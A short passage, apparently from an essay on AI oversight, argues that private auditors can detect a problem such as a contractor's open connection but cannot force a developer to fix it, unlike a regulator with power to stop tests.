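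That would help keep auditors honest, but it would not make a developer fix anything, so Bogen's point still stands. A private auditor can find the contractor's open connection as well as a government inspector can, but if the company refuses to close it, she can only report the refusal. A regulator with the right powers could stop the tests that day.
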